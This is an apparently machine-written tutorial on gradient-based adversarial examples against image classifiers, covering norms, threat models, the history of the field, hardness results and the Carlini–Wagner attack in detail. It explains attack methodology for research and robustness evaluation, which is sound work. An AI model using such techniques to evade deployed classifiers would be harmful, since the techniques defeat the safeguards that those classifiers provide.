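# Gradient-based adversarial examples: how Carlini–Wagner, projected gradient descent and related attacks work, and why they start afresh on each input

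## Classifiers, input gradients and small perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but an image-recognition network labelled every altered picture printed in the paper as an ostrich.

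The usual way to make an adversarial image is to treat the alteration as the unknown in an optimisation problem and search for it using the network's gradients. Nearly all of these algorithms work on one image at a time and reuse nothing for the next. A strong attack may run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, and it is not obvious how much of this repeated computation is necessary.

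### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts each value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and reading the grid row by row turns it into a vector x. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide gives hw numbers, or 3hw if it is in colour, because each pixel then has a red, a green and a blue value. The digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a vector of 784 numbers. Any vector with all its entries in [0,1] is a valid image, and an attack must keep every entry in that range.

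A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one score per class. The raw scores z_1, …, z_m are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier might assign logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to the classes cat, dog and fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier predicts "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is always the predicted class.

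One measure of how well the classifier does on a single image with correct class y is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. In this example, the loss is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a fox. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker adjusts the pixels to raise it.

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others, z_y − max z_j over j ≠ y. In the example it is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reverses the margin's sign, so the attacker maximises it.

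Loss and margin usually move together, but not always. A loss of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of 0.45 for the correct class. The classifier is right if the other two classes have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.50 and 0.05. The loss is the same in both cases, while the margin differs.

### The input gradient

Networks learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find how the loss responds to each weight. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the same procedure can also find how the loss responds to a change in the input. The attacker holds the weights fixed and carries the chain rule one step further, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, a vector with one entry per pixel that gives the rate at which the loss (or the margin, or any other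 output) changes as that pixel brightens.

Computing an input gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The naive alternative is to nudge each pixel value in turn and rerun the network, which takes 785 forward passes for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

For a small network the gradient fits on one line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, give it for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

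∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ_k w_k h_k(1 − h_k) v_ki

Here v_ki is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, h_k is that unit's output, and w_k is its weight in the final sum. The hidden outputs h_k depend on x, so the gradient differs from image to image. By contrast, a linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same for every input, so one direction of attack works for all of them. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so the gradient can nearly vanish when the network is very confident.

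A faint perturbation can do a lot of harm because its effects add up across pixels. Close to x, the change in the margin is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change in that pixel. Suppose each of the 784 gradient entries for an MNIST digit has size 0.02, and the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 1.6, which would be enough to change the classification of the cat above. If the directions are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical change in the margin is smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of 784.

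This is a rough version of the linearity hypothesis, which attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, judge that the linearity hypothesis appears to be true. But the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the image moves away from x, so stronger attacks take many short steps and compute a new gradient at each.

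### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, and its distortion is its size under some norm. For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. L0 and L∞ are the limiting cases. The table lists four of these measures for the small vector δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and for two changes to an MNIST digit.

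| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 2 | 784 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 78.4 | 1 |
| L2 | straight-line (Euclidean) length | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last two columns show how far the choice of norm matters. Under L∞ the change to every pixel is ten times smaller than the single flipped pixel, and under L0 it is 784 times larger. A distortion figure therefore means little until one knows the norm and the pixel scale. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but the literature calls it one. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed.)

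None of these four measures matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but can produce a large distortion under all of them. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the restriction to Lp-bounded changes "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it because it is precise enough to work with, and because they think a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems a good reason to use Lp norms as a test, but it gives little support to any claim that a model which passes is safe.

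### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The usual restriction on capability is a limit on how much the attacker may distort the input. For instance, with an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, since a handwritten 3 is presumably closer to an 8 than to a 1. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

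The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much an attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Gradient-based attacks need only the architecture and weights, which let the attacker compute input gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Score-based black-box attacks use the model's confidence scores or logits, while decision-based ones use only the final label. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

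NIST studies white-box access, which may look unrealistic, because it tests a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also observe that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse.

### Where the subject came from

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter without spoiling the message. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. For some years, many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion strategy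 they could think of. The strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity.

The attack was the weak part. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, replaced hand-made tricks with gradient descent on the classifier's output, subject to a limit on the total change. In their PDF experiments the attacker could only add keywords to a file, because removing content tends to corrupt it. The attack almost always evaded a linear classifier after 5 to 10 additions. It also evaded nonlinear classifiers, though some required a refined version. Attacks computed on a substitute classifier trained on 100 files worked nearly as well as those computed on the real one.

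Szegedy and colleagues reached the same result independently while studying a different question. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to see which features deep networks rely on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, expecting it to appear in the background or in the shape of the object. They used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, and the changes it found were almost imperceptible. For 64 photographs classified by AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0–255 scale.

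Random noise causes far fewer errors than these perturbations, even when it is stronger. In the same paper, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on MNIST to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused errors on 4.3% of the images. The adversarial digits also fooled networks other than the one they were built for, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks. This transferability explains why Biggio's substitute classifier worked, and it was an early hint that some of what an attack finds is not specific to a single model.

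Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within it. They argued that a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Researchers still use both formulations.

### What an attack can prove

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. An attack searches for the failure directly, so it can also be used to measure robustness. Xu and colleagues define robustness at an input x as the distortion of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer on x. This is usually intractable to compute exactly for a deep network.

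If an attack succeeds with distortion 0.5, the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than 0.5 and may be much smaller. Similarly, if a classifier gets 100 test images right and an attack within budget ε fools it on 40 of them, its accuracy on those images against the best possible attacker is at most 60%. In both cases the attack gives an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound guarantees that no perturbation below some size can do harm. Establishing one requires a mathematical proof about the network, an approach Carlini and Wagner describe as sounder but much harder to carry out.

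A failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the search may have missed one. In the PDF experiments, plain gradient descent made the neural networks look much more robust than the other classifiers because it stalled after a few steps on most files, in regions where the gradient was close to zero. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, and the attack evaded the same networks much more often.

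Some defences, by design or by accident, make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a related defence, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks available at the time from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on it every time.

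*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defences published after the release of evaluation guidelines still overstated their robustness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack. Their procedure keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, and trains a new two-class output layer for one image at a time. This layer learns to separate copies of the image perturbed by clearly less than ε from copies perturbed by exactly ε. Once it separates them perfectly, adversarial examples within ε exist by construction, and a competent attack should find one. A random search with a similar number of tries shows how hard the task is.

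An attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the original network, but failing is strong evidence that the attack is inadequate. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two could also be broken.

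## The minimum-distortion problem and its fixed-budget counterpart

Finding the smallest harmful change and finding the most damaging change within a fixed limit are both optimisation problems. In each, the image x is fixed, the perturbation δ is the unknown, and the altered image must still be valid.

### The two problems

Let g(x) be the margin at x and n the number of pixel values. The minimum-distortion problem is:

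minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem for L2 distance and a chosen target class. The untargeted version above follows Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which counts a tie between the top two classes as an error. With that convention, the adversarial image nearest to a correctly classified image x lies exactly on the decision boundary. Its distance from x is the minimum distance, r(x), which is a single number even if several perturbations have that length.

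The fixed-budget problem swaps the objective and the constraint:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

L is a loss such as cross-entropy, and y is the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximization the inner half of a training problem. The attacker picks δ to raise the loss, and the trainer picks the network's weights to lower the resulting loss.

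The two problems are closely linked if the attacker uses the negative margin as the loss. The lowest margin the attacker can reach cannot rise as ε grows, and it first hits zero when ε equals r(x). An attacker who knows r(x) therefore knows whether an attack can succeed at any given budget, and one who can solve the fixed-budget problem exactly can find r(x) by binary search on ε.

Cross-entropy loss is less closely tied to whether an image is misclassified. If there are K classes and the loss exceeds log K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. If the loss is below log 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the image is classified correctly. For ten classes these thresholds are 2.30 and 0.69, and an image with a loss between them may be classified either correctly or incorrectly. An attack could therefore, in principle,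 find the image with the highest loss in the budget, which is classified correctly, and miss one with a lower loss that is misclassified.

### From distances to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images whose minimum distance is greater than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of test images with r(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

Images the classifier gets wrong without an attack have r(x) = 0. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the graph of ρ the robustness–perturbation curve. Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.12. Accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at ε = 0.03 and 20% at ε = 0.05. Solving the minimum-distortion problem for these five images gives the whole curve, while solving the fixed-budget problem for them at one ε gives one point.

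Croce and Hein consider this a clear advantage of minimum-norm attacks over projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget attack, which has to run again for each new ε. Since an attack gives only an upper bound on r(x), the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Comparing two classifiers at a single ε can be misleading because their robust-accuracy curves may cross. Suppose every image has a minimum distance of 0.05 on classifier A, while on classifier B half the images have a minimum distance of 0.02 and the other half 0.10. At ε = 0.03, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At ε = 0.06, A has 0% and B still has 50%.

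Real rankings are unstable in the same way. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores each model at one reference ε using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten models for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) moved by at least two places under L∞.

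The fixed-budget problem is still the natural choice when the threat model sets a definite limit on the perturbation, or when training requires a damaging version of each image rather than the nearest one. It also gives a defence a clear target because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, no allowed attack can succeed if the loss stays small for every allowed perturbation.

### The linear case has an exact answer

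Suppose the margin is a linear function, g(x) = w·x + b, and set the pixel limits aside for the moment. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits how large that change can be:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

To bring the margin from g(x) down to zero, δ must have a norm of at least g(x)/‖w‖_q. Some δ always achieves equality, so:

r(x) = g(x) / ‖w‖_q

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm used to measure δ. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are duals of each other.

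For example, let the image have two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3), and let the margin be g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4, with weight vector w = (3, −4). The margin at this image is 1.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Minimum distance | Best δ | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, 0.16) | (0.48, 0.46) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−0.143, 0.143) | (0.457, 0.443) |
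| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, 0.25) | (0.6, 0.55) |

The three altered images lie at different points on the decision boundary. The L2 solution moves the image at right angles to the boundary. Under L∞ only the largest change counts, so moving both pixels by the full amount gives the same distance as moving one. Under L1 every change adds to the distance, and changing the second pixel is more efficient because it lowers the margin by 4 per unit instead of 3.

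The formula doesn't cover L0, but changing one pixel is enough. The attacker can either raise the second pixel by 0.25 or lower the first by a third, so more than one perturbation achieves the minimum L0 distance.

In the fixed-budget version of this example, an attack with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the margin to 1 − 7ε, as long as the pixels stay valid. At ε = 0.1 the lowest margin is 0.3, so no perturbation within the budget changes the classification. At ε = 0.2 it is −0.4, so the attack succeeds. The margin crosses zero at ε = 1/7, the minimum distance in the table.

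Multiplying w and b by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves every distance unchanged, because the dual norm of w grows by the same factor. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless one also knows how steeply it falls.

The number of pixels matters too. The earlier MNIST illustration had 784 weights of size 0.02. With those weights, a margin of 1 and no limits on pixel values, the minimum distance is about 0.064 under L∞, 1.8 under L2 and 50 under L1.

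*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers share the weakness many people had blamed on deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had found that on MNIST, a linear classifier with light weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel. Extremely heavy weight decay raised that distortion to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

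Pixel limits complicate the answer only a little. If the two-pixel image moves to (0.05, 0), the margin is 0.55 and the L2 formula gives δ = (−0.066, 0.088), which would make the first pixel negative. Clipping that pixel to zero leaves a margin of 0.048, so the image is still classified correctly. The smallest valid change sets the first pixel to 0 and raises the second to 0.1, at a distance of 0.112, compared with 0.110 without pixel limits. Croce and Hein solve this constrained problem exactly under L1, L2 and L∞, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values.

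With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and the attacker computes the distance to each and takes the smallest. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if the correct class's score exceeds one wrong class's by 1 and another's by 2, and the dual norms of the weight differences are 5 and 20, the distances are 1/5 = 0.2 and 2/20 = 0.1.

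### Why a network is harder

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Each ReLU is either on or off, and while none of them switches, the network is exactly linear. The difficulty comes from the switching. This margin for a one-pixel image uses two ReLUs:

g(t) = 1 − 2·ReLU(t − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(0.4 − t)

At t = 0.5 the margin is 0.8, and it falls as the pixel brightens. The linear formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.8/2 = 0.4, and there is one at t = 0.9. But there is another at t = 0.3, only 0.2 away. Gradient descent on the margin misses it because the margin at first rises as the pixel darkens.

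The misclassified images are those with t ≤ 0.3 or t ≥ 0.9. This set is not convex, because it contains 0.3 and 0.9 but not their midpoint, 0.6. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, so an attacker can stop once small steps no longer improve the answer. Here t = 0.9 is a local minimum of the distance, but it is twice as far from the starting point, t = 0.5, as the global minimum at t = 0.3. A fixed-budget attack can get stuck in the same way. With ε = 0.3, small steps from t = 0.5 lead to t = 0.8, where the margin is 0.2 and the attack seems to have failed, although t = 0.2 is also within the budget and has a margin of −1.

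Carlini, Katz and colleagues saw this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), on a small MNIST network whose exact minima they could compute. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial image and ended in a worse local minimum. Replacing the constraint with a penalty doesn't remove the problem, since Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method is exact only for convex losses.

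Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many widely separated local maxima, but the final losses were very similar. This suggests that an attacker seldom does much worse by stopping at one local maximum rather than another. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be a much higher maximum that gradient methods rarely reach.

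### What the hardness result implies

An exact method could solve a linear problem for every on–off pattern of the ReLUs, but k ReLUs have up to 2^k patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This kind of growth is therefore probably unavoidable in general.

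Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One part of the original construction was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange showed that the result still holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or". Give each variable one pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and build a network that computes:

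h(x) = Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j)

Each absolute value can be computed with two ReLUs. The term s_j adds up the three entries of clause j, counting x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. With n pixels, the first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every pixel is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause has at least one true entry. So h(x) reaches n/2 exactly when x encodes a solution.

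This becomes an attack problem if the starting image is uniformly grey, with every pixel at ½, and the margin is n/2 − h(x), which is positive there. An L∞ budget of ½ covers every valid image, and an attack within it can succeed only by solving the 3-SAT problem. A method that computed minimum L∞ distances quickly for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Even an approximate guarantee can be computationally infeasible. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this for L1 distance in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound on the minimum distortion that is within a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

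These worst-case results rule out a method that is both fast and exact on every network, so a fast gradient attack can't be guaranteed to find the minimum every time. They don't show that the minimum is hard to find for a typical photograph on a trained network. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own algorithms produced lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum, and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact solver.

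Reluplex's running times also varied widely. Katz and colleagues tested it on a network of 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For one input, proving that no adversarial example existed within an L∞ distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds, while the same proof for 0.1 took about four hours. For another input, the proof for 0.1 took 14 minutes. Training also affected how often Reluplex finished before timing out. It completed 38 of 90 L∞ searches on the small MNIST network, which had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained version.

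The theorem also does not imply that adversarial examples are hard to find. An attacker needs only one and can check it with a single forward pass, whereas a proof of robustness must cover every image within the budget.

The theorem also has little bearing on whether an attacker must start afresh on each image. The construction above writes the 3-SAT problem into the network's weights and always uses the same grey square as the starting image. The difficulty comes from changing the network, whereas a real attacker often has one network and thousands of images. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time once the number of ReLUs is bounded, as it is for any single network, though the constant factor may be enormous. Work done on one image might still help with the next, but finding out how much requires experiments.

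### What Lp distance leaves out

Everything so far takes the norm as given. Lp norms are popular partly because they make the mathematics easy. The set of perturbations within a budget is convex for p ≥ 1, and the linear case has a closed formula. Carlini, Katz and colleagues call the choice of metric a difficult question. They report that everyone who proposed a defence at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, argued for its robustness in Lp terms.

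Two changes of equal norm can look quite different. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an L2 norm of 2.8, and so does turning eight pixels from black to white. The first change leaves the digit readable, but the second could close a gap in a stroke and make one numeral look like another, in which case the classifier's new answer might be right. The definition of an attack assumes that the correct class stays the same, which a small norm doesn't guarantee.

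The assumption must fail once the budget is large enough. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the uniform grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier gives that square one label, so no classifier can exceed 10% robust accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes. The far end of a robustness–perturbation curve is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's quality, and averages over the curve should stop well before it.

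Small budgets have the opposite weakness, since they exclude nearly invisible changes such as the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier. Robustness under one norm also may not carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model that resists faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L∞, named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. A minimum distance is mathematically exact, but how well it reflects what a person would see has to be judged separately for each norm and kind of image.

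## The Carlini–Wagner attack

The minimum-distortion problem constrains the classifier's label, but a small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged, so the constraint provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. Penalty methods replace the constraint with a term that shrinks as the attack gets closer to succeeding. The attacker then minimises the sum of this penalty and the distortion.

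### The L-BFGS attack

The attack that turned photographs into ostriches used such a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues chose a target class t and solved:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

The loss is usually the cross-entropy of the target class, −log p_t, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The weight c sets the price of distortion. If c is too large, the minimum lies close to the original image and the attack fails. If it is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c. Because c multiplies the distortion, the closest adversarial image should come from the largest value that still succeeds. (Their text asks for the smallest, which would fit a penalty written the other way round.)

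Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its most recent gradients. Their version let them limit each variable, which kept the pixel values valid. They also trained a small MNIST network with a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples mixed into its training data, made for the hidden layers as well as for the pixels. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that L-BFGS finds adversarial examples reliably but takes so much computation that running it inside the training loop was not practical at the time.

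### Choosing the penalty

Carlini and Wagner put the weight c on the penalty instead of the distortion, and looked for a better penalty. They wanted a function f that is at most zero exactly when the classifier assigns the image to the target class. For L2 distance, the problem becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n

They compared seven candidates for f. One used cross-entropy, four used the softmax probabilities in other ways, and two used the logits. They combined each candidate with three ways of keeping the pixels valid, and tested every combination on 1,000 random instances. The best and worst candidates differed by a factor of three in the quality of the results, and the ranking was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The winner was the difference between logits, cut off at zero:

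f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0)

With logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, f is 1.0 if the target is "dog" and 1.9 if it is "fox". It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the others.

Carlini and Wagner ranked cross-entropy, which earlier work had recommended most often, as the worst of the seven candidates. They attribute this to how its gradient changes during the search. The derivative of the correct class's cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p_y. This is one millionth when the classifier is 99.9999% sure of the right answer and one half at a two-way tie. In their measurements, the average gradient of the cross-entropy candidate similarly rose from 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, near the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image. A weight c large enough to get the search moving is therefore about 500,000 times too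 large near the boundary. For one of the candidates based on probabilities, the average value of c was a million.

Logits don't flatten out like this. Along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A single value of c can therefore work along the whole path.

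This explanation doesn't apply to the cross-entropy of the target class, which L-BFGS attacks usually minimise, because its gradient is strong at the start, when p_t is near zero. But this loss never reaches zero, so its gradient keeps changing the input after the attack has succeeded. The two-pixel example from the last section shows how much this matters.

### Finding the weight c

The image in that example is x = (0.6, 0.3) and the margin is g = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4, which equals 1 at x. With two classes, f is the margin cut off at zero. While the margin is positive, the gradient of the objective is 2δ + cw, where w = (3, −4). Setting the gradient to zero gives δ = −cw/2, which moves the image a distance of 2.5c and reduces the margin to 1 − 12.5c. The attack therefore fails for any c below 0.08. At c = 0.08 it reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 0.2, which is exactly the shortest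 distance from x to the boundary.

An attacker who doesn't know the value 0.08 can find it by binary search. Suppose the attack fails at c = 0.01 and succeeds at c = 0.1. The attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the half that has a failure at one end and a success at the other, and repeats.

| c | Best δ | Distance | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (−0.015, 0.020) | 0.025 | 0.875 | fails |
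| 0.1 | (−0.120, 0.160) | 0.200 | 0 | succeeds |
| 0.055 | (−0.083, 0.110) | 0.138 | 0.313 | fails |
| 0.0775 | (−0.116, 0.155) | 0.194 | 0.031 | fails |
| 0.08875 | (−0.120, 0.160) | 0.200 | 0 | succeeds |

Both successful values of c give the same image. Once the best solution has f = 0, raising c increases the objective for failing images but not for that solution, so it remains the best. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property. If the attacker replaces f with the target's cross-entropy and sets c = 1, the minimum moves past the boundary to a distance of about 0.49, more than twice the necessary 0.2, which the logit difference still gives at c = 1.

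### Why a large c makes the search greedy

Although the exact minimum stays the same for every sufficiently large c, gradient descent may not find it, so an attacker still has reason to run the binary search rather than simply set c to 100. In the two-pixel example, the distortion term pulls the image back towards x with a force of twice its distance from x, and the penalty pushes it away with a force of 5c. At c = 0.08, the push is 0.4 and the two forces balance exactly at the boundary. At c = 100, the push is 500, more than a thousand times the pull at any point before the boundary. The search then follows the direction that lowers f fastest, and distance has almost no effect until the classifier's output has changed.

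This matters little for a linear classifier, because its boundary is a single flat surface and the distortion term can move the image along it to the nearest point. A network's boundary is curved and may have several separate pieces near the image, so a greedy search can cross at a distant piece and stay there.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial images were further from the originals. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that succeeded gave a distance within 5% of the shortest distance that any c produced, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. That shortest distance may still be well above the true minimum.

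In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each attack and took 10,000 descent steps for each value, a total of 200,000 steps, or 400,000 passes, for one image and one target class. Targeting all nine wrong classes for a single digit at these settings would take 3.6 million passes. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 steps brought the search to within 5% of its final result 92% of the time.

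### Keeping the pixels valid

The simplest way to keep pixels between 0 and 1 is to clip them after every step. This can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, which base each step partly on earlier ones, because clipping changes the image without adjusting the momentum. Another option is to let the variables go outside the range and clip them only inside the objective. But if a variable drifts to 1.3, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped pixel, so its gradient is zero and gives descent no indication that a lower value would help.

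Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids both problems by searching over a new variable w for each pixel:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image. In the two-pixel example, the search starts at w = (0.203, −0.424) and ends at (−0.040, −0.080), which corresponds to the boundary image (0.48, 0.46). An exactly black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the implementation changes the scaling slightly.

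A small drawback of the change of variable is that nearly black and nearly white pixels move slowly at first. A pixel of brightness v changes with its w at a rate of 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. The rate never reaches zero, so these pixels can still move. For the best objectives, the choice between the three methods made much less difference than the choice of f.

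Because the limits are built into the variable, any standard optimiser works. Ordinary gradient descent, descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable, gave results of the same quality. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam because it reached them much faster.

### Confidence, restarts and rounding

The full version of f replaces the cut-off at zero with a cut-off at −κ:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

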